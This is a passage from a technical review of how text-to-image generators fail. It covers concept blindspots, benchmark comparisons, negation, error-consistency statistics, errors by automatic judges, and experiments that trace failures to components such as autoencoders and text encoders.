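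The failed images occasionally contained part of the concept, such as the string that a bird feeder hangs from or the round hole in a disc, whereas the GANs in Bau and colleagues' study left the object out entirely. A "suppressed" concept may therefore be present in a form that neither DINOv2 nor a person would recognise.

Bohacek and colleagues also examined which concepts occur together. Generated images had about as many co-occurring pairs as real images, but a substantial share of the pairs were different. A model can therefore produce individual concepts at the right rates but in the wrong combinations, which counts of single concepts will not detect.

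### How far the blindspots agree

Bohacek and colleagues correlated the δ values of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with those of each of the other models across all 32,000 concepts. The correlation was 0.82 with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.46 with Kandinsky and 0.41 with PixArt. Squaring these correlations shows that Stable Diffusion 1.5 shares 67% of the variation in its δ values with Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 21% with Kandinsky and 17% with PixArt.

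The way δ works produces some agreement by itself, because every model's score subtracts the same average over the same real images. Let g₁ and g₂ be a concept's average activations in the images of two generators, and R its average in the real images. Across concepts,

Cov(g₁ − R, g₂ − R) = Cov(g₁, g₂) − Cov(g₁, R) − Cov(g₂, R) + Var(R)

If g₁, g₂ and R were unrelated but varied equally, only Var(R) would remain on the right. Each difference would have a variance of 2Var(R), so the correlation would be 0.5, even though the generators had nothing in common.

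That case is extreme because concepts that are common in real images are usually common in generated ones too, and the negative terms then cancel much of Var(R). Some inflation is still likely. If the real images happened to include many parked cars that their captions don't mention, all four models would appear to suppress parked cars. Researchers could remove this effect by scoring the two models being compared on different halves of the captions.

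Correcting for this would probably lower the correlations, which makes the case for different blindspots somewhat stronger. Noise in the generated images has the opposite effect, making the correlations lower than they would otherwise be. A second set of images from the same model would show by how much, but Bohacek and colleagues don't report one. However, two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the correlation of 0.41.

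Differences in set-up are harder to dismiss. All four models generated images at 512 by 512 pixels, but the PixArt version was built for 1,024 by 1,024, so some of its apparent blindspots could come from running it at an unsuitable size. Kandinsky used a different guidance strength and twice as many denoising steps as the others.

The training data is uncertain as well. The main text describes all four models as trained on LAION-5B, but the appendix says they may have been trained on subsets or derivatives of it. Bohacek and colleagues define a blindspot as a concept that is present in the training data but missing or misrepresented in the images. If a developer filtered out most pictures of bird feeders, their absence from the model's images would reflect a gap in the data rather than a blindspot. The correlations are decent evidence that these four systems, run with these settings, lack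 different concepts, but much weaker evidence that a model's design determines which concepts it lacks.

### Exaggerations tied to particular prompts

Bohacek and colleagues looked for a concept that only one of the four models exaggerates and found no clear example. They suggest that exaggerations are approximately universal, which would mean that the models differ mainly in which concepts they omit.

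The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from a manual search through scores averaged over all captions. If 1 caption in 200 describes an angry person and a model adds flames to every such image, the average activation for flames would barely change.

Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, searched for differences of exactly this kind. Their method, CompCon, compares two models in two stages:

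1. GPT-4o looks at grids with one model's images in the top row and the other's in the bottom row, made from the same prompts, and suggests attributes that are more common in the top row.
2. CLIP checks each attribute on the full set of prompts. A prompt counts as "diverging" if the first model's images match the attribute well enough and match it better than the second model's images by a set margin.
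3. GPT-4o describes what the diverging prompts have in common and writes new prompts to fit that description.
4. Both models generate images for the new prompts, and CLIP measures how many of them diverge. The process repeats, and the description with the highest share of diverging prompts wins.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the first stage, which finds the attribute, and the other two find the prompts that trigger it.

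PixArt tended to add flames to images for prompts about rage, grief or resilience, while SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, did not. PixArt also tended to add wet streets for prompts about bleak, empty cities. SDXL-Lightning tended to add other elements, such as circular mandala patterns for serene, cosmic themes. In a comparison of newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed African American people in media and communication jobs significantly more often than Playground 2.5 did.

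These look like exaggerations specific to one model, but CompCon has no real images for comparison, so PixArt could be drawing wet streets too often or SDXL-Lightning too rarely. One result is clearly an omission by SDXL-Lightning. When prompts placed something new or luxurious in an abandoned setting, such as a dilapidated mansion or a gutted apartment, PixArt showed the decay but SDXL-Lightning often left it out.

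CompCon also makes mistakes. Dunlap and colleagues tested it on 60 artificial differences. They created each one by generating two image sets with the same model and adding an attribute to the prompts for one set. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 a partial one, CompCon's top suggestion for the attribute scored 0.60 on average, and its top five suggestions scored 0.68. The best competing method scored 0.47 and 0.62. GPT-4o did the scoring, but its judgements agreed with people's nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

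Dunlap and colleagues' results make it doubtful that exaggerations are universal. They better support the claim that models share the exaggerations that appear across many captions, such as heavy shadows, but have their own habits for particular subjects. Comparing the generated images with real photographs of the same subjects would show which of those habits are excessive.

### Rare concepts and preference training

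Bohacek and colleagues found that concepts active in many of the real images tended to have smaller errors than rare ones, and that rare suppressed concepts had especially large errors. They conclude that many blindspots come from the long tail of the data, the numerous things that each appear in only a few images.

This is plausible, and it would explain why models with overlapping data share some blindspots. But the measure of rarity comes from the same 10,000 images as the errors. A concept that appears in five of those images could easily have appeared in two or ten. If the scores involve rescaling, such chance differences could produce extreme values for rare concepts even in a perfect generator. Counting concepts in a separate, much larger sample would be a cleaner test. Rarity also can't fully explain white areas on documents, because plain white paper is common.

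They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model further on pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. They compared ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version whose U-Net was further trained with DPO. For each caption, they measured the distance between the concept activations of the real and generated images. With DPO, the median distance was lower and the distances varied less. Both versions used the same text encoder and autoencoder, so the change must have come from the U-Net.

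Bohacek and colleagues interpret this as a closer match to the real distribution of concepts. But a smaller distance can also mean less variety. Suppose a concept's activation has a variance of v among real images that fit a given caption. A perfect generator would produce images with the same variance, and the average squared distance between a real image and an independent generated one would be v + v = 2v. A generator that always produced the average activation would have an average squared distance of only v. It would score better than the perfect generator even though its images never varied in how strongly they showed the concept. Since earlier work has linked this kind of further training to less varied output, comparing δ before and after DPO would have been more informative than comparing distances.

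Memorization can also lower the distance. Bohacek and colleagues found repeated templates, such as the same clothing outlines, in the generated images closest to their real counterparts. The models had apparently copied these templates from frequent training images. The largest distances often came from vague or inaccurate captions, although some revealed real blindspots.

### DINOv2 as the judge

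The 32,000 concepts come from DINOv2, not from the generators, so a low δ shows only that DINOv2 responds less to a generator's pictures than to real ones. The generator may still have the concept internally. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiment with hands, a small adjustment to the model's weights produced much better hands than the model generated by default.

The dictionary also covers only what the SAE could learn from ImageNet photographs. An artefact that occurs only in generated images, such as waxy skin or meaningless lettering, may have no entry. Missing concepts would then be easier to detect than invented ones, which could partly explain why suppression seems more common than exaggeration.

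The method may also miss small errors. If DINOv2 responds in the same way to five fingers and six, a model that always draws six will show no blindspot for hands. Bohacek and colleagues open their study with malformed hands and groups of four objects as examples of blindspots, but none of the blindspots they discuss in detail involves either. Conversely, if DINOv2 reacts to some texture that all diffusion models leave in their images, several concepts will look suppressed or exaggerated in every model, and the generators' failures will look more alike than they are.

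Even a reliable entry has to be named, and Bohacek and colleagues tried to automate this by showing ChatGPT-4o an image with a heatmap of where the concept was active. For a concept that responded to wood texture in the background, ChatGPT-4o described the ring in the foreground, even after a longer explanation of the heatmap. It gave the right answer only when they masked out everything outside the active area. They ended up naming the reported concepts by hand.

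The most direct check would be to repeat the measurement with a second encoder. The lists would probably overlap only in part, since DINOv2 shares many concepts only loosely with other encoders in Thasarathan and colleagues' joint dictionary. Blindspots that appeared with two quite different encoders would be much more convincing than those that appeared with one.

The choice of encoder matters even more for newer generators trained with REPA to match DINOv2. Such a generator may do well on the distinctions that DINOv2 makes and badly on those it misses, and a DINOv2-based test would miss the same failures. The other methods are also limited by the models they use. Bau and colleagues could find only what their segmentation network recognises, and Dunlap and colleagues rely on GPT-4o to identify differences and on CLIP to confirm them.

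The blindspots are probably out of date as well. The version of Bohacek and colleagues' study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 still covers the same four models, released in 2022 and 2023. All four are diffusion models, and all of Bau and colleagues' generators were GANs. Each study therefore found different omissions within a single family, and neither shows whether a GAN and a diffusion model differ more than two diffusion models do. Bohacek and colleagues' method would allow that comparison, because it needs only captions and finished images. Researchers could give the same 10,000 captions to an autoregressive or GAN-based text-to-image model and check whether the correlation between its δ values and those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 falls below the 0.41 and 0.46 found within the diffusion family.

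## Whether models fail on the same prompts

A blindspot profile averages over thousands of images, so it can show that two generators both draw too few bird feeders, but not whether they leave them out of the same pictures. Benchmarks check images prompt by prompt, but researchers usually publish only the averages, and models with equal averages can fail on different prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested current models on 801 difficult prompts. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement on 14.9% of them and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro on 15.1%. On prompts that require a calculation, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 6.5% and Seedream 20.8%. On written text, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 30.4% and Seedream 19.0%, so the two models almost certainly fail on partly different prompts.

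### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image classifiers with one another and with people. It works for generators too, because it only requires a record of which prompts each model got right. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' accuracies. The observed agreement is the share of prompts on which both succeed or both fail. If the failures were independent, the expected agreement would be

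expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same prompts. A negative κ means they share fewer failures than expected by chance.

Suppose two models each succeed on 800 of 1,000 prompts and both fail on 120:

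| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 720 | 80 |
| A fails | 80 | 120 |

The observed agreement is 0.84 and the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so κ = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on only 40 prompts. Model B fails on 60% of the prompts where model A fails and on 10% of the rest. With the same two accuracies, κ could range from −0.25, if the models never failed on the same prompt, to 1, if they always did.

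When two models differ in accuracy, κ cannot reach 1. If A succeeds on 90% of prompts and B on 60%, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if B fails on every prompt that A fails. A low κ between a strong model and a weak one may therefore mostly reflect the gap in accuracy.

The number of prompts also matters. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 trials per model and an accuracy of around 75% and no higher than 90%. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±0.07 with 1,000 prompts but ±0.2 with 100.

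Error consistency also doesn't measure how a model fails. If the prompt is "three cats" and one model draws two cats while the other draws a dog, that counts as a shared failure.

Geirhos and colleagues found that classifiers with different architectures could make very similar errors. Among sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the highest κ on line drawings was 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average κ was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and a ResNet-50. The similarity between networks is a good reason not to assume that a new architecture will make different errors. However, all sixteen networks learned the same task from the same photographs, which could explain much of the similarity.

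### From GenEval to GenEval 2

Early tests of image generators relied on human judges. For *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022), Conwell and Ullman asked 169 people whether images from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 matched prompts about 15 basic relations between objects or people. Only about 22% of the images did. A year later, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt automated the scoring in *GenEval*, which uses an object detector and other vision models to check images from 553 short prompts for the right objects, counts, colours and positions.

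Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) tested DALL-E 3 and other systems on relations, numbers and negation. According to *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), prompts with negation failed most often, and no model scored above 50% when human raters judged whether its images matched the prompts.

GenEval is now too easy to show where models differ. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), human judges found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image satisfied 96.7% of the original prompts after a language model added detail to them. That leaves about 18 failures, too few for a reliable κ. *GenEval 2* therefore introduces 800 harder prompts, each combining three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts and relations), as in "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". For half of the prompts,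 people checked each atom in the images. The table gives the share of atoms that each model got right without expanded prompts.

| Skill | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1 dev | Bagel | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 55.1% | 88.4% | 92.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Attribute | 30.4% | 68.3% | 75.9% | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Count | 22.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
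| Position | 11.7% | 37.0% | 50.6% | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Verb (such as "chasing") | 17.8% | 44.4% | 57.8% | 71.1% | 86.7% |

Counting was hard for every model, while their scores differed more on relations. Qwen-Image and Gemini were level on counting, but Gemini led by 10 points on position and by almost 16 on verbs. The lead on verbs is less secure than it looks, because it probably comes from only seven judgements. All the verb scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests about 45 judgements per model.

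The models differ more in overall strength than in which skills they are weak at. A model that does better than another on one of these skills usually does at least as well on the others, and all five do best on objects and second best on attributes.

### Current models on harder prompts

Hu and colleagues' prompts cover nine skills. A language model first checks the easy requirements of each prompt, and an image that fails any of them scores zero. For most of the hard requirements, the system draws boxes or lines on the image to mark the evidence, and a program then counts or measures it. The table gives the share of prompts for which an image met every requirement.

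| Skill | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | Seedream 5.0 Pro | FLUX.2 dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 41.5% | 30.4% | 19.0% | 1.4% |
| Instructions that defy common sense | 27.8% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 3.6% |
| Symbols (circuits, sheet music) | 25.6% | 20.5% | 18.9% | 4.1% |
| World knowledge | 10.5% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Physical consistency | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1% | 13.2% | 10.4% | 1.4% |
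| Space and perspective | 11.2% | 18.4% | 9.9% | 5.6% |
| Hidden calculation | 38.1% | 6.5% | 20.8% | 1.1% |
| Consistency across the image | 24.4% | 9.8% | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| All prompts | 23.9% | 14.9% | 15.1% | 3.5% |

None of the 20 or so image models that Hu and colleagues tested reached 20% on world knowledge, physical consistency, quantity or space. The models' scores differ most on written text and hidden calculation. Each skill has about 89 prompts on average, so a gap of one or two points is only one or two prompts, but the gaps on these two skills are much larger.

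Some of those gaps may have little to do with the network that draws the image. GPT-Image-2.5's score on hidden calculation rose from 6.5% to 55.8% when GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts. Two products could therefore differ on this skill because only one works out the answer before drawing.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, another language model, draw the pictures by writing code for a web page. It scored 40.5% overall, well ahead of every image model. But its three weakest skills were physical consistency, space and world knowledge, the same three as for Nano Banana Pro (the best image model), even though the two systems make pictures in completely different ways. These skills may be hard for any current system, or the prompts or marking may be stricter for them. Hu and colleagues also chose prompts that are difficult for current models, so the models' failures probably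 overlap less in ordinary use than these scores suggest.

### Diffusion and autoregressive models

Comparisons of commercial products are weak evidence about diffusion versus autoregression, because the products also differ in size and training data, and companies often do not disclose their models' designs. In *Know, Then Draw*, Mao, Ge and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training several generators of about 400 million parameters on the same number of image samples. One was a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Another learned to predict image tokens autoregressively, and a diffusion component then learned to turn its representations into pixels.

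On the original GenEval, the version with autoregressive training did much better than the pure diffusion model on prompts with two objects (66.7% against 47.5%), somewhat better on counting (40.0% against 33.8%) and worse on colours (81.9% against 87.2%). The two-object gap of 19 prompts out of 99 is probably not due to chance, though the colour gap of five prompts out of 94 could easily be.

This suggests that the way a model learns can change which skills it lacks. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of design. The autoregressive stage also learned from tokens based on a language model's vision encoder, which the pure diffusion model did not have, and both versions used diffusion to produce the final pixels.

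### Negation

Almost every generator has trouble with prompts that rule something out, such as "a desk without a lamp". Gautam and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts, one asking for a concept and the other excluding it. Three vision models scored how clearly the concept appeared in each image. The difference between the two scores measured how well the generator obeyed the negation, with 1 being a perfect result.

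FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all scored below 0.04. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did better, at about 0.09, and the gap remained when the open models received the same prompts. Midjourney v7 was close to the open models, although it had only 228 pairs. All six models failed by drawing the unwanted concept anyway, and they hardly ever drew it only when the prompt excluded it.

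The same wording was also difficult for the three open models. They did best when the prompt replaced a word with its opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and worst when it used phrases like "no streetlights".

An image can satisfy a negated prompt by accident, though, if the prompt excludes something unlikely to appear anyway, such as a flying cup. To limit this, *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) excluded only things that could plausibly appear. It also required every object in the prompt to be present, so a generator could not pass "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Nine of eleven models scored lower on one negated statement than on one positive statement. Average accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3%, whereas accuracy on whether two objects were near each other barely changed.

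Negation also changed which model came first. FLUX.2 dev, a diffusion model, did best on a single positive statement, and Janus-Pro-7B, an autoregressive model, did best on a single negated statement. One model is weak evidence about autoregressive models in general. A model that was largely insensitive to colour words would also do badly on prompts for a red cup and fairly well on prompts for a non-red one.

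*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of the field, describes negation, counting and spatial relations as common weaknesses. It attributes them to architectures that are built to produce plausible pictures and, in its view, are poorly suited to discrete logic. The newer benchmarks support the claim that these weaknesses are common, but the explanation is harder to assess. Captions seldom mention what is absent from a picture, so generators that learn from similar captions could all struggle with negation, whatever their architecture.

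### How much overlap the scores imply

No one seems to have published a figure for error consistency between two current image generators. The best data for calculating one is probably in Elfatairy and colleagues' benchmark. They generated four images per prompt with each of the eleven models and say they release results for individual prompts. Gautam and colleagues release their images and scoring code, so it should also be possible to calculate how much the models' failures overlap on negated prompts.

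Published average scores are little help in determining whether models fail on the same prompts. In the human study by Kamath and colleagues, Gemini satisfied 31.0% of whole prompts and Qwen-Image 26.8%. These two scores are compatible with any κ (agreement beyond chance) from −0.40 to 0.90.

Both models satisfied 58% of the shortest prompts, but Gemini satisfied only 4% of the longest and Qwen-Image only 2%. If their failures were independent among prompts of the same length, κ over the whole benchmark would still be 0.18, because long prompts are hard for both. A positive κ over a mixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of a shared weakness. Comparing the models' failures on prompts of similar difficulty would be more informative.

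High failure rates also guarantee overlap. Gautam and colleagues had people examine images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 generated from the same 300 prompt pairs, and the unwanted concept was still visible in 87.3% of the images from the negated prompts. At that average, both models must have failed on at least roughly 75% of the negated prompts. Two models failing independently at that rate would both fail on about 76%, so the overlap, though large, doesn't show that the same prompts are difficult for both.

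### Luck of the seed

Because repeated runs of one generator disagree, the choice of random seed makes two models look less alike than they are. Suppose that, over many seeds, model A fails on prompt i with probability fᵢ and model B with probability gᵢ, and that both fail on the same share q of prompts overall. With one image per prompt, κ is on average close to

κ(A, B) = Cov(f, g) / q(1 − q)

Comparing two separate runs of model A gives

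κ(A, A) = Var(f) / q(1 − q)

The second value is below 1 whenever the seed matters. Dividing by the self-consistency of both models removes the effect of luck:

κ(A, B) / √( κ(A, A) × κ(B, B) ) = correlation between f and g

The same κ between two models can support opposite conclusions about whether they fail differently, depending on how consistent each model is from run to run. If κ is 0.5 between the models and also 0.5 between two runs of each model, the corrected value is 1, and exactly the same prompts are difficult for both models. If κ between runs is instead 0.8, the corrected value is about 0.63, and some of the difference between the models is real.

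The correction requires at least two images per prompt from each model. Kamath and colleagues' human study of GenEval and the main test by Gautam and colleagues each used only one. In a smaller test with four seeds, Gautam and colleagues found that 93% to 94% of their labels stayed the same, but many labels would match by chance because more than 70% of the images fell into a single category, "weakly rendered".

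### Errors by the automatic judge

Errors by the judge can hide shared failures or create the appearance of them. Random errors lower κ. In the example with a κ of 0.5, a judge that reversed 10% of its verdicts at random would lower it to about 0.27.

Systematic detector mistakes are more dangerous because they can look like a weakness the models share. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, independently of each other. A detector does not recognise the objects in 15% of the prompts and marks every image for those prompts as a failure. The measured κ would be about 0.74, although the true value is 0.

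GenEval's detector makes mistakes of this kind. Kamath and colleagues found that it mistook a dining table drawn by Bagel for a bench, and a toothbrush above a bus for a bird. The detector had learned from photographs in which such objects look different or appear in other settings. The mistakes became more serious as generators improved. GenEval's automatic score was within about three points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. On the newer benchmark, an automatic judge gave four leading models an average of 31.4% for verbs, while people gave them 65.0%.

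A judge can also get the averages right while mislabeling individual images. Gautam and colleagues' automatic method found the unwanted concept in 85.3% of negated images, close to people's 87.3%. But when the method and people sorted prompt pairs into five categories, such as "success" and "always present", they agreed on only 42% of the pairs (κ = 0.09). Much of the disagreement came from a stricter threshold for calling a concept present. Still, a comparison of two generators based on those labels would mean very little.

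The markings that Hu and colleagues add to the image make the judge much more reliable. On 117 hard questions, they raised its agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%. Over all 365 questions in their human study, agreement was 95.3%.

They also tried other language models as judges and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 gave the same answer 96.7% of the time. If GPT-5.6 also agreed with people 95.3% of the time, and the two judges made independent mistakes, they would agree with each other on only about 91% of questions. Their higher agreement suggests that they share some mistakes, or that some of the human answers are wrong. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores images for the GenEval 2 prompts with two judges from different model families and averages over four seeds. This is good practice, but it would not remove errors that both judges make.

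Hu and colleagues leave a prompt out of a model's score when the system cannot mark the evidence on the model's image. This happened more often with weaker models (its frequency had a correlation of −0.92 with the model's score). Any comparison of two models would have to use only the prompts that remained for both, which could leave out many of the weaker model's worst images.

Even the wording of a question can affect how well a model's answers agree with people's. Elfatairy and colleagues asked language models whether a bench was wooden and whether it was non-wooden. With the negated wording, agreement between InternVL3.5-8B and people fell from a κ of 0.69 to 0.50. Elfatairy and colleagues instead used detectors and fixed rules, which reached a κ of 0.72 with people, slightly above the 0.66 between one annotator and the majority of the others.

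### Generators as classifiers

Classification avoids most of these problems because the correct answer is known in advance. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tests three image generators as classifiers on the same images. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models and classified by denoising, as in Clark and Jaini's tests. The third, Google's Parti, is autoregressive and selected the label that made the image's tokens most probable.

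The generators' errors resembled people's more closely than ordinary classifiers' errors did. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Imagen went by shape in 99% of the cases where it chose one of the two objects. People also mostly go by shape, whereas many ordinary classifiers go by texture. Learning to generate images may therefore lead models with quite different designs to recognise objects in a similar way.

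However, agreement with people doesn't determine how much the generators agree with each other. Suppose that two generators and a group of people each mislabel 200 of 1,000 images, and each generator has a κ of 0.3 with the people. Each generator then shares 88 errors with the people, but the two generators could share anywhere from none to all of their errors with each other.

Labelling is also only a proxy for drawing, as the failures with hands show. Two generators could label every photograph of a hand correctly and still fail on different prompts for images of hands.

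### Language models

Researchers have measured shared errors on a much larger scale in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It also found that language models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, which is a concern for image benchmarks too. These results make it plausible that better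 image generators will also share more of their failures. However, an image can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, and the random seed has a much larger effect in image generation. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the trend in language models, because accurate models that choose the same correct answer are then counted as sharing an error.

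## Tracing a failure to its cause

To fix a failure, developers have to know which part of the system causes it, and they usually find out by comparing models. If every generator garbles small lettering, the likely cause is something they share, such as training data, a reused component or the judge that scores the images. A failure that appears in only one generator probably comes from that model's own design, data or training. These are reasonable first guesses, but either can be wrong.

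### Why comparing finished models misleads

Models with no parts in common can still fail in the same way if the task is hard for any design. When models trained on different datasets share a failure, the data may still be the cause. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared several large image-caption datasets and found that concepts common in one tended to be common in the others, despite major differences in size and curation. Two companies with separate datasets could therefore both have too few pictures of bird feeders.

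A failure that only one model shows can come from its sampling settings, or from the lack of a language model that rewrites prompts before generation. It can also come from several differences at once, as in the three models that *InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares. All three are autoregressive, so they use an image tokenizer, a kind of autoencoder that turns an image into a grid of entries from a fixed codebook and then back into pixels. The text score measures how closely the lettering in an image matches a requested paragraph, with 100% for a perfect match.

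| Model | Tokenizer | Image size | Text score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | LlamaGen | 384 pixels | 32.3% | 0.80 |
| Control model | LlamaGen | 512 pixels | 79.9% | 0.81 |
| InsightAR | InsightTok | 512 pixels | 95.8% | 0.82 |

InsightAR scores almost 64 points higher than Janus-Pro, but the new tokenizer accounts for only 16 of those points. The control model, which had the same training as InsightAR but kept the old tokenizer, already scores 48 points higher than Janus-Pro. Those 48 points must come from the larger images, the training data (which included synthetic pictures of text) or other differences in training. Without the control model, a reader would credit them to the tokenizer too.

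A faulty part can also look harmless because another part often fails first. Suppose a word comes out right only if the network plans the correct letters and the autoencoder preserves them, which it does half the time. A perfect autoencoder would raise accuracy from 45% to 90% if the network plans the letters correctly 90% of the time, but only from 10% to 20% if it does so 20% of the time.

### A comparison that could settle a case

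Suppose generator A loses small lettering, generator B keeps it, and a researcher suspects A's autoencoder. A convincing test would look like this:

1. Sort the failures by type. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026), which describes a system for repairing prompts, uses eight types, including missing objects, wrong counts and illegible text. If an object is missing, its colour does not count as a second failure. Otherwise a missing red cup would also look like a problem with colour.
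2. Give both generators the same prompts, several random seeds and matching sampling settings, and have people check the judge's verdicts.
3. Test the suspected part alone. For an autoencoder, this means compressing and rebuilding real photographs of text.
4. Retrain A with B's autoencoder and change nothing else.
5. Retrain B with A's autoencoder.
6. Measure an ability that the swap should not affect, such as counting large objects.

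If lettering improves in A and gets worse in B, while counting stays the same, the lettering failure moved with the autoencoder. The swap in B matters because A might have improved with any new autoencoder. Retraining should also use more than one random start, since two runs of the same recipe can differ.

Yue and colleagues carried out one of the two swaps. The nearly constant GenEval score serves as the check in step 6 because GenEval does not test lettering. Few researchers can afford to run the full procedure on a large generator, so most of the evidence comes from small models or from tests of a single part.

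### Rare and badly captioned concepts

*Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) relates Stable Diffusion's accuracy on ImageNet categories to how often each category occurs in LAION-2B, a large part of LAION-5B. An image classifier checked whether each generated picture showed the requested category. Accuracy was high for common categories and dropped sharply in the rarest quarter.

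Many of those rare categories had still appeared thousands of times in the training data. The paper hypothesizes that the model can draw a rare concept, but only from a limited range of starting noise. If so, generating a few hundred images from one prompt should produce some correct ones, and the failure would reflect unreliable generation more than missing knowledge.

Some rare categories may be hard for the classifier to recognise, so its accuracy on real photographs of the same categories would provide a useful baseline. Even with that correction, the relation between frequency and accuracy would only be a correlation, like the one Bohacek and colleagues found between rare concepts and larger errors. A stronger test would be to add or remove training images of one concept and retrain the model, much as Georgiev and colleagues did with the images that influenced a single picture.

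Because it is hard to count a concept directly in billions of images, *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) counts it in their captions. A language model lists synonyms for the concept, a text search finds captions that contain them, and a language model discards captions in which the word means something else, such as a construction crane when the concept is the bird. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the search retrieved 400 million captions from LAION-2B in five hours.

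This method misses everything that captions leave out. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* looked for concepts in images and captions separately and found that 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, shared no concept. Photographs of a bird feeder with captions that mention only the bird may teach a generator what feeders look like without teaching it to draw one on request. If so, captions that mention the feeder would help more than additional photographs captioned the same way. Retraining on the same images with new captions would show whether the failure comes from the captions or from too few images of the concept.

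### The text encoder

The most direct way to test a text encoder is to replace it. *A Survey of Diffusion Based Image Generation Models* (2023) reports that Imagen's developers tried several encoders, and that the largest T5 encoder did better than smaller T5 encoders and CLIP encoders of similar size. This is good evidence that the encoder matters, but an overall ranking doesn't show which failures the encoder causes.

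In *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, Wu and Summa (2026) looked for signs of failure before image generation begins. They calculated a "stress" index from the text encoder's output alone, and it separated common combinations of concepts from rare ones in Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3. This result does not establish that the text encoder is also the place to repair the failure.

Their interventions suggest otherwise. Adjusting the text encoder's output brought it closer to the intended representation, whereas changing the later cross-attention layers raised the share of images with the right colour, though by only 2.7 percentage points. The denoising networks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL showed the same mismatch. The signal was easiest to read deep in the half that shrinks the image, but strengthening selected layers improved colour most in the half that expands it again. The study of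 locations used six prompts, so a larger test could easily find different locations.

A successful repair is also weak evidence of where a failure began. A change to the cross-attention layers may only compensate for vague output from the text encoder.

### Small text and faces in the autoencoder

Of the possible causes, the autoencoder is the easiest to test alone, because the test needs neither a prompt nor a generator. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) passed 6,000 images containing 76,126 pieces of text through autoencoders and tokenizers, then read the results with text-recognition software. They kept only text that the software had read correctly in the original images. They also measured the effect of resizing the images without an autoencoder. The table gives the share of words read exactly right at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

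| Processing | Small text | Large text | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 95.2% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 83.7% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 74.9% | 98.5% | 89.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 31.4% | 96.3% | 67.8% |
| LlamaGen tokenizer | 3.3% | 67.6% | 27.2% |

Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder destroys most small text but preserves nearly all large text. It is therefore a likely cause when a generator that uses it garbles a distant shop sign, but probably not when the generator garbles a headline. The autoencoders ranked in the same order on faces. At 256 by 256 pixels, the average similarity between original and rebuilt faces was 0.42 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.70 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.76 for FLUX.1, compared with 0.93 for resizing alone.

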